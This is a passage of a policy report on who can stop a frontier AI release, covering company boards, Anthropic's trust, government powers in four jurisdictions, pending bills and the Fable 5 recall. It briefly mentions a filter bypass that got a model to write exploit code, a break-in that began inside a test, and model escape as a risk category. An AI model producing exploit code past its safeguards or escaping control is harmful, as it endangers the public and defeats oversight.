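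Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had joined the board before he became chief executive in 2019, but D'Angelo was the only member of the new board who had. This fits the pattern that Coles and his colleagues found, although Altman had co-chaired the board since 2015 and may have had a say in choosing all of them.

Blocking one release disrupts a company less than dismissing its chief executive. The staff keep their leader and most of the value of their shares, so they have less reason to revolt. Kolter testified that OpenAI accepted two formal requests for delay, which suggests that a limited power over releases can work even though dismissing the chief executive did not.

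### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

TIME reported that during the turmoil at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. That answer would reassure an investor, but anyone who wants a check on the company would want to know what the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do in a similar dispute.

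Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, Class T, which lets its trustees elect directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the share brings no financial gain or loss and that the trustees cannot sell it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design in which the trust would begin with one of five board seats and end with three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It is a "purpose trust", so its trustees serve a stated aim rather than a list of beneficiaries. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the trust's board majority to 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis.

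#### Seven seats after the stock listing

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, and the shares began trading on 19 November. The company now has five classes of share, and the public can buy only Class A. Founder LLC, which Anthropic's seven co-founders own, holds one Class F share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary stockholder matters.

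The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) credits the trust with four of the seven board seats. La Nación gives a more detailed account, in which the fourth seat comes with a condition:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three | The other stockholders, among whom the founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote | Nobody |
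| One | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, for both appointment and removal |

La Nación expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's nominees, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, and that it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Amodei, a founder, therefore has a say over the seat that gives the trust its board majority.

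If the trustees believed the board was letting dangerous models through, they could replace three directors on their own, but they would need four votes out of seven. They could not remove the seventh director without the committee's consent, even if that director sided with the founders. The founders would face the same difficulty, since they can fill only three seats and the trust must nominate the seventh director. In a serious dispute, the seventh director, whom both sides had accepted earlier, would probably decide the outcome.

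Even four votes would not let the trustees run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves or give orders to the directors they elect. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

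#### Choosing the trustees

The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. The trustees have no stake in the company, which strongly protects them from the financial incentive that OpenAI's staff felt in 2023, but the consultation gives Anthropic a chance to discourage the choice of a candidate it dislikes.

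Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026. It then had four members and planned to add a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The others were Cuéllar, a legal scholar, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, who comes from global health. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* objected that this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The objection has some force, since the trustees must judge whether the directors understand a model's risks. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Trustees without technical training could still do the job if they had expert staff who reported only to them.

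#### Amending the trust

From the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust or the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company explained this in 2023, adding that the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that the unpublished trust agreement might leave the trustees with no real power. The follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, used a copy of the company's charter from the State of Delaware to report the voting threshold for changing the trust, but offered only slight reassurance about the trustees' power.

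The stock listing has made this question more important. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, Anthropic has given its founders and staff a lawful way to override the trust, as Altman and his staff did to their board by threatening to leave. Anyone assessing the trust should check the current charter for the threshold for overruling it and work out which groups could reach that threshold together.

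The founders' control could eventually end. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not, and The Standard reports that directors would serve staggered three-year terms. The trust would keep its seats if its own share were still in force, and its position might be stronger because it would face scattered stockholders instead of a united group of founders. But thezvi expects this change to come only after the most powerful AI systems have arrived.

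### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the corporation (Fortune, 2026), a simpler and broader power than Anthropic's trustees have. But the two boards overlap, so to replace directors who had approved a dangerous model, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the corporation's board.

Fried, who has written about corporate "guardians" of this kind, told Fortune that the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and that Altman had selected the current board himself. Fried did not expect the directors to do anything drastic soon. Overlap between the two boards does have one advantage, because the Foundation's directors learn what the company is doing without having to ask. OpenAI has a better arrangement for Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He sits only on the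 Foundation's board but can attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer, so he hears the discussion without sharing responsibility for the decision. The Foundation could extend this arrangement to the whole committee.

### Founders who can outvote everyone

At some developers, one person can replace the directors, usually because that person owns shares with extra votes. If 14 of a company's 100 shares carry ten votes each and the other 86 carry one, the owner of the 14 casts 140 of 226 votes, or 62 per cent. Meta is close to this example. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes with about 13 per cent of the shares. Meta's directors can refuse his requests, but he can elect different directors at the next stockholders' meeting.

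Other stockholders can do little to correct him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that for years Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it. Stockholders could warn of harm but could not make Meta act on the warning, though the case did not involve frontier models.

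Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in early 2026, and SpaceX's listing in June concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times. Meta and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for an independent board committee. In a company with one controlling stockholder, that stockholder decides whether the members of such a committee keep their seats.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic in the same tradition, but there are two differences. First, Founder LLC needs a majority of its seven members, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, must persuade at least three others. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders. Second, the founders have no vote on the three directors the trust elects outright. Still, the seven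 have worked together for years, mostly as executives of the company, and a launch that one of them wants will often suit the rest. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces their personal stake in the share price, though the charities they support would also gain if the price rose.

### Terms to put in the appointment rules

- People with no post or shares in the company choose the members. Otherwise the chief executive can fill the committee with grateful colleagues.
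- Only listed causes, stated in writing, justify removal from the committee as well as from the board. This prevents a reshuffle just before a disputed launch.
- Each member serves one term of about six years, and the terms end in different years. Members then have no reappointment to court, and nobody can replace a majority at once.
- Members receive a flat fee and no shares, and may not work for the developer or its investors for two years afterwards. A refusal then costs them nothing, and an approval cannot earn them a job.
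- No member sits on the board whose decisions the committee reviews, though members may attend as observers. This prevents directors from judging their own decisions.
- The committee has a protected budget for technical staff and a lawyer. It can then check management's summaries, and have its reasons ready in writing when staff and investors ask for them.
- No stockholder vote can change these terms without the committee's consent. Otherwise founders and staff can abolish the check when it first gets in their way.

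## Establishing what a government can do to a release

Founders with enough votes can rewrite their company's charter but not a statute, so a government with the legal authority to stop a release could do so even if everyone inside the company wanted it. Of the four governments compared here, only China's requires a developer to satisfy officials before launching a model to the public.

Someone reading a law on AI releases should look separately for the power to test a model, to demand information about it, to delay or refuse its release, and to withdraw it afterwards. They should also look for the ground on which officials may act and for a court that can overrule them. In December 2026 the position was roughly this:

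| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | If the developer agrees | Yes | If the developer agrees | Developer tests to official standards, and officials can check |
| Demand information | Not under the June order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delay or refuse a release | No AI law allows it | Commission can restrict a model, but developers need no prior approval | No AI law allows it | Yes, for services to the public |
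| Withdraw a model | Only under other laws, such as export controls | Yes | No AI law allows it | Yes |
| Ground | Depends on the other law | Breach of the AI Act, or systemic risk | None | Security and content rules |
| Challenge | Depends on the other law | EU courts | Nothing to challenge | Review by officials, or a lawsuit |

### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives them a procedure for frontier models:

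1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
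4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. Suppose Larkmoor gives the government a model on 1 September and plans to share it with three banks on 1 October. Government testers find that the model can break into a simulated power company. They can ask Larkmoor to wait, but Larkmoor may still share the model with the banks on 1 October and release it to the public whenever it likes. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not be subject to the procedure.

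The May draft of the order would have given the government longer access, at 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines in the United States, but both versions of the order ruled out such a system.

The bar on licensing is narrow, however. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't rely on the order to require one, but they can still use other laws, and section 5 preserves the agencies' existing authority. Later that month, the Department of Commerce used export law against Fable 5. Section 5 also gives no one a right they can enforce against the government, so if officials kept Larkmoor's model for 45 days, Larkmoor could not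 sue under the order.

#### Who checks the NSA

The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they depend on the Department of Defense. The proposal therefore protects better against bias toward developers than bias toward the government.

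The NSA also has a use for the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memorandum, signed three days after the order, in which the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that wants a model for its own work might be reluctant to offend the developer, or might want the model kept from everyone else. Either motive could affect its judgement, and outsiders cannot see the benchmark results that would help them tell whether it had.

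#### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

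It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because publishing a test of hacking skill would help developers train for it and might help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because the government could publish who conducted a review, how long it took and which developers took part without revealing any test questions.

Even a well-run voluntary scheme would have gaps. The Congressional Research Service lists three possible ones: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. But the institutions the order builds may matter more than what it permits. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, with "significant institutional architecture" underneath. Once a benchmark and a review team are in place, Congress could make participation compulsory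 with a fairly short law.

### The centre that tests models for Washington

Before the order, developers gave the government access through a small office in the Department of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence". Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the center's parent institute major new models before and after their public release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds Google DeepMind to the companies that work with the center voluntarily.

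These agreements let the government test a model but not block its release. They also leave outsiders dependent on what the centre chooses to publish, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on AI systems. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The US centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in.

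Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. If the centre gained staff but lost the freedom to publish unfavourable findings, it would do better technical work but be less effective as a check on risky releases.

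### What the states can do

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in its RAISE Act in 2025, but removed it through amendments agreed with the governor before the law's start date.

According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California and New York now rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, while Illinois has added yearly outside audits. None of the three appears to let a state official block a release. A state can punish a developer that breaks its own published plan, which gives the developer a reason to follow the plan but also to write a vague one.

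### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from their advanced capabilities. The law presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model during training, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before launching it.

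If the Commission has concerns about a model, it can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

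A developer that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company competing closely with rivals might consider paying that to keep its model on sale, though it would also face further action from the regulator.

Before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation. Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal, the strongest measure, which the Commission only has to find "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality would still apply, and a developer can ask the EU courts to annul a decision. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But bringing a case doesn't normally suspend the decision, so even if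 the developer wins, its model could be off the market for months first.

#### The AI Office and the scientific panel

The officials who do this work belong to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. The Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A decision to withdraw an American model would affect both jobs, and the commissioners who decide are politicians nominated by national governments.

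A scientific panel is meant to make oversight more independent. Its experts must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can start an evaluation. However, the Commission selects the experts and need not act on an alert. The panel is fairly independent, but the power to stop a release lies with the Commission, which is a political body.

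Outsiders can learn most about the Commission from the alerts it declines to follow. If it had to publish its reasons each time, outsiders could see whether it disagreed with the experts about the risk or had some other concern.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests frontier models, often before release, with developers' consent. No statute requires developers to provide a model, wait for the results or fix what the institute finds. A minister who wanted to stop a launch would have to find another law that applied.

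The institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, so it can produce better evidence. Its inability to ban a model may also help it get access, since developers have less to fear from showing it one. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline the next test, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and several other ministries issued the country's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, this requirement applies to chatbots. The provider tests its own system against official standards, which cover political content among other things, and submits the results to the Cyberspace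 Administration's provincial office.

In China, a filing is formally a notification, but officials can decline to register it, and a company can't properly launch without the registration, so refusal works as a veto. After launch, officials can inspect the service, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and order its suspension. The law lets a company ask for official reconsideration or sue, but the courts and the regulator both answer to the Communist Party.

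This veto is limited because the rules exempt companies that build or use a model without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't need to file, and one that only publishes the weights for download may be able to argue that it isn't offering a service. Officials could therefore stop a Chinese company from opening a chatbot to users in Shanghai while copies of the same model were already on computers abroad and impossible to recall.

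### Bills that would give Washington a veto

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main proposals for frontier models. Four of them would let someone stop one:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Main limit on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The NSA, through its recommendations | Before release | The model can go out if the review runs late |
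| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | After a reported incident | Must first consult other officials |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Department of Energy | Before release | Applies until the developer complies with the testing programme |
| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn 2026 | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | Before or after release | Only for near-term risks of mass harm |

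The American AI Security Act comes closest to a general system of approval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

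Allowing developers to launch after 60 days without a completed review protects them from indefinite delay, but it makes the veto depend on the agency's staffing. Suppose the NSA has one review team that needs 25 days per model, and four developers submit models on the same day. The team finishes on days 25, 50, 75 and 100, so two of the four developers may launch after day 60 without a completed review. A government that wanted every model released could leave posts unfilled and avoid having to approve a dangerous model in writing.

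The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the shutdown power would probably not have applied to the event that prompted the bill.

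The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that developers could not release a system until they had complied with the programme. As these accounts describe it, the bill penalises developers that refuse to take part. It is much less clear that a developer who took part and got terrible results would have to stop.

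The FRONTIER Act, which has the best-known sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains no such veto. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how it would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by outside organisations. The original version would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

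Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, Democrats would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A mandatory veto over releases is therefore unlikely to become law soon unless the president supports it or many Republicans break with him.

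### The argument over mandatory approval

OpenAI called for mandatory federal testing of frontier models in June 2026, and by August it had also asked policymakers to give the Commerce centre more money and support. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* that the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily".

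The American record gives this side a good argument for compulsory testing. The earlier agreements left out some frontier developers, and a developer with something to hide is the most likely to stay out. But testing and approval are separate powers, so anyone who wants a government veto has to argue for that as well. If Congress only made the tests compulsory, Larkmoor would have to show its model to the government but could still release it whatever the tests found. OpenAI's position is consistent with a system in which OpenAI makes the final decision.

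#### The case for self-policing

The Trump administration's case begins with the benefits of new models. In its June order, the administration says it will not stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" and wants secure technology in use quickly to meet threats. On this view, delays also cause harm, because a hospital that could have used a new model to repair its software stays vulnerable while officials deliberate. Defenders of the policy can add that a developer's engineers understand its model better than any agency with a budget of $10 million.

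In September the administration turned this into the White House accord, which the president described as self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord has six signatories and one page of commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Federal guidance on incidents takes the same approach, advising developers to start or resume risky work only when their leadership is satisfied, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports.

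These measures may well improve the information that reaches a company's board. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a company can stop its own launch. But the accord gives no official the power to act if a company's leaders wrongly conclude that a model is safe to release, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

The administration has not relied on self-policing consistently either. It asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. If officials believe that some releases are too dangerous to leave to the developer, they need a procedure to follow, and the accord has none. Meanwhile, the administration has opposed modest rules elsewhere. In February it told Utah's senate it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His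 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill then died, although it would not have given Utah the power to block a release.

#### The libertarian objection

Libertarians worry more that officials would misuse a veto than that they would miss a risk. A company that needs permission for each launch must avoid angering the people who grant it. Officials could use that leverage to demand changes to what a model will discuss or to reward a friendly company with a quick decision, and they might never need to refuse anyone openly. China's filing system shows that a government can combine a safety review with political control.

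American courts faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing rules violated free speech, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The panel drew on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, which requires a censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove its case there. The full court set the panel's ruling aside when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. Whether releasing a model counts as speech remains unsettled.

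That test is useful even if the constitution doesn't require it for AI. The EU's powers do fairly well on judicial review, but the developer has to bring the case. China's do badly. The June order does too, because it gives developers no enforceable rights, although it also gives officials no veto to abuse. The libertarian objection applies most strongly to the powers that American officials already hold under other laws. Nobody wrote those laws with model releases in mind, and refusing to pass an AI law would leave the powers in place.

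Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to passing. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

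Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since the Department of Commerce had used export law to make it withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's draft would also make a justified veto hard to use. Commerce would need evidence that would satisfy a judge before the harm occurred, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed caused harm on this scale. This suggests that few cases would qualify, though it doesn't prove the threshold is too high, because the threshold concerns future risk.

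Congress could lower that obstacle while keeping judicial review. It could let Commerce hold a release for 14 days on its own authority and require the developer to hand over its test results during that time. The hold would end automatically unless a judge extended it. Officials would have time to check whether their concerns were justified, and if they held a release because they disliked the company, they could delay it for at most two weeks before having to justify the hold in court.

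## Checking a government's decision for political loyalty

An official who blocks a model to please the president can give the same reason as one who fears a cyberattack. Outsiders rarely see the motive, but they can look at how the official reached the decision:

- Did officials publish the reason? They can keep technical details secret and still say what kind of danger they found and who assessed it.
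- Did they fix the standard beforehand? If officials write the standard after they know whose model is under review, they can fit it to the company.
- Did they treat rivals alike? If the same bypass defeats the filters of two companies and only one has to withdraw its model, officials owe an explanation.
- Could the official refuse the head of government and keep the post?
- Can a court review the decision, and soon enough to matter?

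A bad answer doesn't prove that political loyalty drove the decision, since honest officials in a hurry also skip explanations. But if all five answers are bad, nothing would have stopped a political decision, and no outsider could have recognised one.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The main American test of these questions lasted three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the company's statement on the night of the order give most of the dates:

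- 9 June. Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public behind strong filters. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for using Anthropic's models in cyber defence.
- 12 June. At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality at once, so it switched the models off for everyone.
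- 26 June. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
- 30 June. Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order applied to people inside the United States because export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the country. It formally barred only foreigners from using the models, but in effect it was a recall. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

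#### The warning and its source

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had by then described their evidence only orally. The company later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that the government referred only to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon.

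Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, and its cloud business sells access to Claude models. It loses money when Anthropic's best model goes offline, so it had little reason to invent a flaw. Amazon also makes competing models, but its stake in Anthropic gave it a much stronger motive to keep Claude available. The public record does not show whether Amazon took the report to officials itself, or whether it expected them to pull the model.

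Amazon's credibility is a stronger reason to believe its warning than to endorse how officials responded, because they could have fully believed the report and still given Anthropic a week to repair the filter.

#### What changed before approval

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, quick warnings of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would also help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder,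 had reportedly replaced Dario Amodei as the company's lead negotiator.

The new filter addresses the stated concern. Providing computing power for government research has much less to do with that concern, and a critic could call it a concession made to win approval. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but, according to the company blog Paubox, saw in it "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

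Anthropic also disputes that the original bypass was serious. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought so of the old safeguards, the case for a recall was weak. But this is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the centre could settle the point by publishing its own assessment.

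#### The five questions applied

Officials published no detailed reason for the order, and no public standard told a developer how bad a bypass had to be before the government would act. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four things:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
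3. how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
4. how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first. Officials might have scored it higher, but both sides would have had a specific number to argue about.

Lutnick could not have counted on keeping his post if he refused the president, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. A court would not have been much help either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on reviewing federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but few would want to sue while the same department was deciding whether to let their product back on the market.

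### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The closest available comparison is the government's treatment of OpenAI. In late June, about two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

The request is some evidence of equal treatment, because OpenAI had no comparable public dispute with the Pentagon and officials still held back its new model. But the government disrupted Anthropic's business more. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic received an order three days after its launch and had to cut off paying customers that evening. Officials had an earlier opportunity to ask Anthropic for a delay, since Anthropic says it worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. This weakens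 a possible defense of the government, that officials couldn't ask for a delay once the model had launched.

A request also leaves less to examine than an order. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge in court, and it had just seen what could happen to a company that launched first. CNA quotes Altman as accepting extensive safety tests but disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers". Officials who help decide which banks or software companies get a powerful model first can also misuse that power by favouring companies whose owners support the president. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, and the list of partners once the limited launch is over, would let outsiders check for this.

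### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

People are suspicious of the Fable 5 order because of an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks over how the military could use Claude then failed. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not run fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

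On 3 March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, determined under two laws that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The designation lets his department bar Anthropic's products from its systems and from the work contractors do for the department. The government normally reserves the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

This decision was about purchasing, and Anthropic remained free to release models to everyone else. But unlike the Fable 5 order, it led judges to examine the officials' motives.

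#### Two courts, one set of facts

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a sensitive system. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised it.

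In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers risks from "any person", and the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found no link between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, and concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

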